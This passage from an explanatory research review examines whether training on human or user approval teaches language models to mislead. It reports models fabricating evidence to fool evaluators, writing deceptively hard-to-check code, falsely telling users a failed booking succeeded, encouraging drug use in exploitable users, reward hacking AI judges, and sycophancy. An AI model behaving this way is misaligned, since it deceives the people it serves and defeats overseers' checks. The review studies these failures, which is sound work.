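| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
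| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 percentage points. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Without this restriction, the rates could have changed because the model failed on different questions after RLHF. The sampling design implies that each comparison uses roughly 100 questions.

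The table also shows which answers received the extra approval. Approving a correct answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate, whereas approving a wrong answer raises both. In programming, the two rates rose by almost exactly the same amount, so if correctness stayed constant, nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. The same arithmetic for the task-specific reward model implies that evaluators approved more wrong answers and slightly fewer correct ones.

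After RLHF, the evaluators were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than chance. Even before RLHF, they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. They had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed, so the reading task was close to the case in which raters cannot check at all.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones. The share was 71 per cent with the task-specific reward model, 76 per cent with the general one and 90 per cent in programming. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049, just under the conventional limit of 0.05. The p-value was 0.003 for both reading set-ups. People tried at least as hard after RLHF. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions, and on the programs they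 spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

### How the wrong answers changed

To find out why evaluators had accepted more wrong answers, Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts. Before RLHF, some of the evidence the reading model invented was irrelevant or made no sense. The model also might begin by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After RLHF, its invented evidence fitted the answer better, its selected quotations looked more relevant, and its arguments were more consistent.

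The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on following the logic. Wrong programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one case, a wrong program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find. The researchers chose their examples as illustrations, so the examples do not show how common each change was. The evidence for the loss of readability is stronger, because the researchers also measured it across the wrong programs, which had fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more complicated branching after RLHF.

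Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong answers with a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. Other researchers had used a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model they had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3 per cent at telling flawed programs from sound ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50. Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. They concluded that methods which catch deliberately trained deception may miss unintended deception.

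Their model may also have been unaware that its programs were faulty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a falsehood detector should target only known falsehoods, where a model believes one thing and asserts another. A model that doesn't know its program is faulty has no contrary belief for a probe to find. Newer probes do well on known falsehoods. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), they scored at least 98 per cent on politically motivated falsehoods from every model except the smallest. But an earlier set of probes often gave false alarms on harmless sarcasm or recital, according to the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026). Probes may therefore help against an assistant that knows it is wrong, but they offer little protection against an honest mistake that the assistant argues well.

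### Faults in the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) began by trying to build on the study. They reran the reading task with the general reward model and, as in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. But their trained policy almost always answered with the same letter, either A or B depending on the run. The fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released, which had not yet gone through RLHF, already answered B 88.5 per cent of the time. This seemed suspicious, so they examined the code.

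The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as lacking the information needed to answer the question. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens at once, so some shortening was unavoidable, but the code's limit was about 8.5 times lower.

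The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Because the policy was mostly guessing and the reward model scored only how plausible the argument sounded, training had almost no way to make the answers more accurate.

The original paper does not discuss either limitation. A table in its appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy, even though the policy received a shortened version, so a careful reader could not have learned from the table what each model was given.

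In the programming experiment, the code cut off roughly 30 to 35 per cent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged denser programs, which would partly explain why they became harder to read. But in the first version of the critique (2025), they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of the effect in programming.

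### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the reading task for the general reward model. To give both the policy and the reward model the full story, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the instructions for both models. Accuracy rose from 49 per cent before RLHF to 72 per cent after it, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. The policy improved this much even though they had instructed it to focus on "clarity and persuasiveness".

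Another advantage of the repaired reward model was an automatic check, described in its instructions, that marks whether each quotation matches the story word for word. Invented evidence had helped mislead the human evaluators, and most people who rate a chatbot's answers have no such tool. The repaired run therefore shows what RLHF can do with a well-informed judge, and real raters may be much less well informed.

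In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but withheld the stories, as the original code had. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the failure to learn correct answers. But the reward hacking, which they define in this run as accuracy falling while the reward rises, did not return. This undermines their claim that the missing information entirely explains the reward hacking. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have contributed, and they did not test which.

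Their definition of unintended sophistry is also narrower than the claim in dispute. It requires only that approval grows out of proportion to correctness. A policy whose accuracy stays at chance could still be learning to convince people, and only tests with human evaluators could show whether it was.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, rerun the training with the task-specific reward model, or retrain the programming model. They had an academic budget, and each run occupied eight high-end graphics processors for about three days. They argue that a policy generally has to exploit its reward model before it can fool people in the same way, so the human result should weaken once the exploitation disappears. This inference is reasonable for their set-up, but untested. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they note that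 this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from user feedback. But they think the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in standard training with paid annotators, and that the published figures are probably much too high.

### The reply

In a reply included in the first version of the critique, Wen and colleagues described their experiment as a model organism, the field's term for a model that researchers build with a particular failure to study it. They said they had designed the flaws in the reward models on purpose but had not intended the deception. They had not prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive people, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

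The researchers had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long article. They also cited two earlier debate studies in which the judges could not read the passage either. As for the shortened stories, they said that several popular training programs cut long inputs, and that many companies outside the leading laboratories may lack the computing power to avoid this.

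The comparison with the debate studies is weak. As Chandna and colleagues point out, the judges in one of those studies had other ways to assess an argument, including a tool that verified quotations. The reward model had none of these, and it could not look up a quotation, which even a hurried person can do in three minutes.

The reply makes a fair case that the experiment was worth running, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have used a standard RLHF pipeline. A reader made the same complaint in a later comment on the critique, writing that neither they nor researchers citing the study had understood it as a model organism. The reader had also used an AI model to search the original code. It flagged the truncation and a few possible errors in the PPO implementation, but the reader had not checked them.

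### When neither the model nor the judge can find the answer

The two sides can at least agree that if neither the policy nor the judge can determine which answer is right, the policy can learn only to persuade. It cannot make its answers more accurate, and the judge could not reward it for doing so. They still disagree about how often developers train models under these conditions.

Despite the critique, the human study is still evidence within those conditions. The policy learned to satisfy a reward model that had no access to the story, and its arguments also convinced people who had the story in front of them. Policies often exploit reward models with answers that look absurd to people, so this result was not inevitable. A developer who trains a model against a poorly informed judge therefore cannot count on better-informed people to notice the problem, at least when those people are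 in a hurry.

The programming experiment suggests that the problem extends further. The policy saw the whole problem description in about two thirds of cases, and its reward came from running real tests, though only the two easiest. Its programs still became more misleading without becoming much more correct. Nobody has retrained this model without the length limits, so it is uncertain how much of the increase would remain.

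### Later experiments

As of October 2026, no known study has repeated the human study. In the closest later work, *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the buyer could see at most the price and had to ask about the rest. Another language model played the buyer and rated the assistant before finding out whether the product met the buyer's needs. As RLHF progressed, the simulated buyers' satisfaction rose, but the true value of their purchases fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing.

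Liang and colleagues then ran a study with real users, who made better choices and were more satisfied with an assistant trained on ratings given after the simulated buyer learned the outcome of the purchase. The study compares two ways of training. It does not measure how often people accept false claims before and after RLHF, so it does not replicate the earlier human study.

The same team examined these models' claims more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (2025). When the assistant had no information about a feature that the buyer wanted, it claimed that the product had it 20.9 per cent of the time before RLHF and 84.5 per cent afterwards. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. The odds of claiming the feature rose about 21-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second, so having the correct information only modestly limited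 the increase. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that RLHF had left the model uncommitted to reporting the facts more than confused about them.

These shopping results broaden the condition suggested by the reading task. A policy can learn to mislead even when it has the correct answer, as long as the rater doesn't have that answer when rating. However, a language model supplied all the training ratings, and the assistants were again small Llama models.

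Experiments with AI judges support the same conclusion. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a policy with 1.5 billion parameters that was rewarded when a larger model accepted its answers. Late in training, that judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and other judges accepted 76 to 99 per cent. In one accepted answer, the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Its accuracy did not improve under the judge's reward. The policy was capable of improving, because its accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. A smaller policy showed no clear improvement with either reward.

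*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks that, like many research questions, have no reference answer. The researchers trained policies against small AI judges and had a much larger model score the same answers. The training judges' scores rose to very high levels, while the larger model's scores eventually fell. The fall was less severe, but still occurred, when the training judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring. The larger model may also have been biased, and no human established which answers were better.

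People may also be easier to mislead when an assistant presents only one side. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was very high when people saw only the case for an answer, and lowest when they saw the case for and against it. The study did not compare models before and after training, but it identifies a style of answer that a hurried rater would rate highly.

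### How closely research resembles these experiments

A research assistant usually has much better access to the truth than the reading model did, because it can often read the whole paper, run the code and inspect the data. Its raters may be in a worse position. Someone who rates a literature summary rarely reads every paper it cites, and a reward model that scores the summary without those papers is as poorly informed as the one that never saw the story. The shopping assistant is a closer parallel than the reading task, because a research assistant may also know things the rater doesn't.

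At one extreme, both the assistant and the rater can establish the answer with a formal proof or a calculation, and the repaired experiment suggests that approval training can then improve accuracy. At the other extreme, nobody can yet look up the answer or run a decisive experiment, as when the question is whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on much more capable ones. The assistant may be guessing, and the rater has only its argument to go on. AI safety research contains many questions like this, and the disputed reading experiment represents them quite well, even if it misrepresents ordinary RLHF.

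The experiments may overstate the danger in some respects. The reading model had to choose one of two answers and defend it, whereas a research assistant can report that the evidence is inconclusive. That option helps only if raters reward honest reports of uncertainty, and the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues penalised refusals more than factual errors. The evaluators also had only minutes for each answer. A research team may spend weeks on a result and find the error when a later experiment fails, but the rating may already have been used in training by then. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test more or less capable evaluators, or feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong.

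Today's assistants are also far more capable than any of the models in these studies. They can find the right answer more often, which gives a well-informed judge more correct answers to reward. They also attempt harder problems, where fewer people are competent to judge their answers. It is hard to predict from the smaller models in these studies which change will matter more.

A developer could measure how closely its training resembles these conditions. For a sample of training questions, it could check whether the policy had enough information to find the answer and whether the judge had enough to recognise it. Chandna and colleagues could make the first check on the shortened stories with a single prompt to GPT-4o, because the full stories contained the answers. Open research questions have no complete text to compare against, so both checks would need experts with plenty of time.

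## Training on the ratings of ordinary users

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for correct judgements and had a known solution for every question. By contrast, a user who rates a chatbot's answer asked the question themselves, may be hoping for a particular answer, and usually has nothing to check it against. They are also the person the answer was meant to convince. If a wrong answer convinces them, the developer receives the same thumbs-up as for a right one.

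Developers still have good reasons to train on such ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that user ratings cost the company nothing and keep arriving after release. They also track the satisfaction that keeps people using the product.

### What a model knows about its rater

A model normally has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so training can only teach it tricks that work on annotators in general. When users rate answers, the model has information about them from their message, the earlier conversation and any stored memory. Williams and colleagues therefore expect user ratings to be easier to exploit than annotator ratings, except when annotators chat with the model themselves and so also reveal something about who they are.

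The exact solution for training against a reward reweights each prompt's answers separately, so the best answer to one kind of user does not depend on how common that kind is. Suppose 2 users in 100 give 1 point for flattery and nothing for honesty, while the other 98 do the reverse. A policy that is honest with everyone averages 0.98 points, and one that flatters everyone averages 0.02. A policy that can tell the groups apart and flatters only the 2 users averages 1. If the prompts contained nothing to distinguish the groups, honesty towards everyone would be best. Real training uses a limited sample of conversations, so it might never produce a policy that gains the last 0.02 points.

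### Simulated users who can be swayed

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of training an assistant on user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and put it in four kinds of conversation. Some users wanted support with a problem such as drinking or gambling, and some wanted to book a flight or a restaurant table. Others asked whether to try something risky for the first time, or asked a political question that revealed their views. Another language model played the user and rated the replies. After each round, the researchers trained the assistant on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using a version of Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only individual ratings, not comparisons.

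At first, the researchers made every simulated user exploitable, meaning that harmful replies could win a good rating. Within a few rounds, the assistant was encouraging users with problems to drink, steal or take drugs. In the booking conversations, the system returned an error that the user couldn't see, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to carry on as if it had never tried to book. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

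The researchers then made only some of the users seeking support exploitable, by giving them background notes that described people who were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other users' notes described independent people. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and give the rest appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not mention gullibility, so it could identify the exploitable users from other differences between the groups.

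Standard tests often miss this behaviour. Even when every user was exploitable, training often had no effect on the assistant's scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, its scores matched the original model's. The assistant's written reasoning was also a poor warning, because when the researchers asked a trained model to reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

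Williams and colleagues tried two countermeasures, and both did less than they had hoped. One was to mix conventional safety data into the training. Even at 75 per cent of the mix, this data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the support conversations. It did improve the assistant's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the fix had worked.

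The other countermeasure used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter harmful conversations out of the examples of good behaviour. The researchers tried several versions of the filter, and none was clearly best. Filtering often reduced the harm, but in the booking conversations it led the assistant to switch from falsely claiming success to steering users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to recognise. In the support and political conversations, the filter removed much of the blatantly harmful material, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained.

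The researchers simulated these ratings and decided what exploitable users would reward, so the experiment can't show how many real people are like that. They also acknowledge that the conversations about risky choices were unrealistic, because they gave users who took the risk a good experience. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result doesn't depend on one model, although all the models tested are small by current standards. The experiment does show that a simple training method can find a very small group of exploitable users if their messages reveal that they are exploitable.

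### How people rate a chatbot that takes their side

Research on real people suggests that many of them do reward agreement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite.

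In the other two experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the Reddit users. The table gives the estimated effect of the supportive reply, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
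|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

The supportive version changed people's minds about their own conduct, and they rated it more highly. In the imagined disputes, it moved their views away from the judgement of outsiders, so they gave better ratings to advice that had probably misled them. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts.

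Users rated the supportive version only modestly higher. If ratings are roughly normally distributed, the published figures for the real conflicts imply that a random user of the supportive version would give a higher rating than a random user of the other version about 59 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.37, so training would multiply the odds of a supportive answer by about 1.4 at pressure 1 and by about 6 at pressure 5. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody in the study compared two replies side by side, but they suggest how a mild preference could have a large effect under strong optimisation.

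Participants often called the supportive chatbot objective or fair. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. The reply had more influence on participants who thought its source was objective. Developers therefore can't assume that people will give misleading advice lower ratings, or that an "AI" label will protect them.

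Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral version, part of the difference may reflect people's dislike of a chatbot that calls their behaviour unacceptable. The experiments also concerned personal conflicts, in which people want to think well of themselves. A chemist probably needs less reassurance when asking about a solvent, but may want it quite badly when asking about their own hypothesis.

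### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

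In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback while trying to improve the model's default personality. On 2 May, it added that the update had combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, and that each had looked beneficial by itself. One change was an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

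A new reward can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point when the model agrees with a user's mistake, and the thumbs signal adds 2. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20 per cent, agreeing lowers the model's total reward by 0.4 points. If the weights are 60 and 40 per cent, agreeing raises it by 0.2. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights in either account.

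OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. Its accounts show that the updated model was more sycophantic than the previous one and that the update included a reward for thumbs-up ratings, but not that this reward caused the problem. The rollback reversed all the changes at once, and OpenAI did not report training the same model with and without the reward. It also said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence that memory generally does so.

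OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these user trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward. A trial that measures how pleased users are will make a model look better if it has learned to please them at the expense of accuracy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

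Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs ratings, which it called often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first account, OpenAI had said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users personalise the model further. Long-term satisfaction is a better target because people have more time to discover bad advice. Personalisation is riskier if the developer also trains on the resulting ratings, since it gives the model more information about what will please each user.

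### Meta's experience with user signals

A team at Meta decided against using user reactions as a direct reward for its social chatbots, even though its goal was to increase engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or a further message, but concluded that these signals were "unsuitable for direct optimization in online RL", meaning reinforcement learning on answers that the model writes during training.

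The team found that users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it led to a better answer later. They waited for the answer before giving one, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, and the predictor learned to give flattery high scores. It could also predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation, because people react differently to romantic role-play and image generation. And it relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages instead of the quality of the latest reply.

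Nie and colleagues also report that their twelfth version failed. On conversations from real users, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, which is unusually high. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7 per cent. In a live trial, engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now treats any win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign. But this precaution protects engagement, and a model could stay below that threshold while misleading people who enjoy talking to it.

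Meta continues to train on approval. Its main reward comes from trained annotators who choose the more engaging of two replies, and it still uses predicted user reactions to help rank sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning. Meta has a commercial reason to keep retraining. In one trial, a model trained on conversations with the latest version produced 10.6 per cent more engagement per active user than one trained on conversations with older versions.

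Other developers have used the signal more directly. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes RLUF, an earlier system that trained a reward model to predict positive reactions from live users. RLUF improved results in live use, but its developers had to balance pressure towards reward hacking against helpfulness and safety. The paper proposes predicting several specific behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction, so that developers can see which behaviour raises the score and discourage it if necessary.

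### Scientists who rate their own assistant

If a laboratory trained its research assistant on ratings from the scientists who use it, those scientists would resemble ordinary users in the ways that matter most to the objection. A scientist whose next paper depends on a hypothesis would like to hear that the data support it. The assistant would also have its raters' drafts, code and earlier conversations, and could learn from them which scientists accept a confident summary and which ask for the raw numbers. In a group of 40, a single scientist is 2.5 per cent of the raters, slightly more than the exploitable share in the simulated experiment. A scientist could be exploitable without being gullible, since even an excellent biologist may be unable to judge the statistics.

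A small group could also supply enough ratings for harmful behaviour to appear. If 40 scientists each rated 20 answers a day, they would produce 800 ratings daily. Williams and colleagues typically sampled 160 starting points per environment in each round, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Real ratings are less consistent than simulated ones, so the laboratory would probably need more of them, but it would soon have enough.

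A research assistant could face a similar choice to the assistant in the booking experiment. If a simulation fails overnight, it can report the error, hide it or suggest that the simulation was not worth running. Scientists can read the logs, which the simulated users could not, and someone may discover a hidden error when they try to use the result. Advice to drop the experiment is harder to catch, because good colleagues give the same advice and there will be no result to check it against. The bias against clarifying questions would matter too. Asking which control group the scientist has in mind may save a week's work, but the assistant is unlikely to get a thumbs-up for it.

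In other respects, the laboratory is better placed than a consumer company. Its scientists know more about their subject than most users do, and their colleagues will challenge their conclusions. It also gains nothing from longer conversations. Most importantly, later results often show that an answer was wrong, so the laboratory could wait for those results before rating answers, or correct its ratings before the next round of training.

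The laboratory could also ask a colleague with no stake in the project to rate each answer, without telling the assistant who that colleague is. Tailoring an answer to the scientist who asked would then do less to raise its rating. A laboratory that buys a commercial assistant has less control, because its supplier may already have trained the model on millions of other people's ratings. When choosing between versions, it can still avoid OpenAI's mistake by testing them on problems with known answers as well as asking its scientists which they prefer.

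## Which training stages produce persuasion, and whether it returns after removal

Approval training reweights answers that a model already writes, so its effect depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. If pretraining and supervised fine-tuning have already made the model persuasive, it will stay persuasive even if the developer drops approval training. If most of the skill comes from approval training, a developer who removes it may bring it back by training on ratings again. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing the same model after each stage of training. Most studies that do this measure sycophancy, because researchers can score it with a program instead of recruiting readers.

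### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy after every training stage. They used three tests, with AI models as judges. In the pushback test, the model answers a mathematical or medical question, then faces increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The score is how often it gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test, a user describes their background and beliefs and asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50 per cent would mean no lean towards the user. In the social test, a user asks for advice, and the judges assess how often the reply validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise.

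| Test | Model | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
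| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine rows, the average rise was about 0.3 points. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, raised the social scores by 27 to 35 points.

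The 92 per cent figure somewhat understates the effect of preference training in the opinion test, because a score of 50 there means no sycophancy. Tülu 3 scored 34.8 points above that level after fine-tuning and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so by this measure pretraining and fine-tuning together supplied 83 per cent of the sycophancy. More than half of it was already present in the base model.

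OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose most in its last training stage, which used verifiable rewards. That stage added 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 for preference training. We can't tell why from the scores, and Tülu 3 gained only 1.5 points from the same kind of training, but the OLMo 3 result suggests that a model may become more agreeable even when nobody rates its answers.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data that might be responsible. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones. Adding this direction made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic on 20 test prompts but barely affected OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the direction. Fine-tuning data and preference data scored about equally on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference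 examples, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all used for fine-tuning. Preference training may still contribute, because the answers marked as preferred scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models. The top-scoring texts also contained many words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track a cheerful tone.

The most serious limitation is that much of the fine-tuning data came from leading AI models that had already gone through preference training. A small model trained to imitate their answers may pick up habits that human approval produced in the larger models, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure this influence. A developer who skips preference training could therefore still get some of its effects through the fine-tuning data.

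### Why studies of the same stages disagree

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 3's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during preference training and stayed high afterwards (*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*). In their test, the model answers a factual multiple-choice question and the user simply tells it that it is wrong. In the pushback test that Yang and colleagues used, preference training raised the model's score by only 3.3 points.

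Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such conflicts in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from five families and found that "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. A model may defer to a claim in the prompt before it has answered, or it may give way when the user objects to an answer it has already given.

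Yao and colleagues also distinguished a model's firmness from its openness to influence. Suppose a model's own answer leads the user's by 1 in log-probability, which makes it 2.7 times as probable. A comment that shifts this difference by 2 toward the user's answer will change the model's answer. If further training widens the lead to 6, the same comment still shifts the difference by 2, but the answer stays the same. They found that training after the base stage made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. Counting only changed answers may therefore make a model look less sycophantic when it has only become firmer, which also makes its mistakes harder to correct.

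Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But the base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without giving a reason ("Are you sure? I don't think that's right"). The later checkpoints gave way more often, however firmly they had held the answer. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held loosely and 6 to 52 per cent of those they held most firmly.

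This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier model from the developers of OLMo 3. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. OLMo 2's base model was excluded from the conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter. Base models are hard to test in conversation, which may be why researchers disagree about them more than about finished assistants.

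*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) covers more model families and reports similar variation. In most of them, the pattern of yielding to a user's stated opinion was more than half formed by the end of supervised fine-tuning. It passed the halfway point during preference training in two families, during reinforcement learning in one, and only in the final model in two others.

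The preference training that made OLMo 2 more likely to abandon a correct answer also made it better at giving practical advice to people in distress. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tested the model for advice that attends to the user's feelings but misses the user's goal. The failure rate was 35.2 per cent in the base model, 24.8 per cent after fine-tuning and 9.6 per cent after preference training. The covariance theorem allows preference training to improve one behaviour and worsen another, because the two need not covary with reward in the same way.

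Preference training also isn't always training on approval. In about half of the comparisons for OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote the preferred answer, one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected answer, and nobody rated either. Blank and colleagues found that training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training on pairs that an AI judge had compared. Their paper's title suggests this happens because the model picks up a habit of agreeing from data that look neutral.

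*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) supports that interpretation. The researchers had an AI judge label the preferred and rejected replies, but could not find a sycophantic signal in them. Removing 30,000 pairs picked out by a probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting persuasive-looking examples from the preference data to keep persuasion out of a model.

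### An experiment that changed only the reward

Comparisons between training stages are weakened because the data, the training method and the amount of training all change at once. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, changed only what the reward favoured. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring its answers against a written rubric. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one rubric rewarded the value and another rewarded its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but the supportiveness rubric included a penalty for answers that "challenge the user's position".

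After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for a value failed to challenge a claim that needed correction 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for models rewarded for its opposite. The gap of 2.95 points is small, but all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. The gap was also still growing when training stopped, having risen from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500. For supportiveness alone, it reached 6 points.

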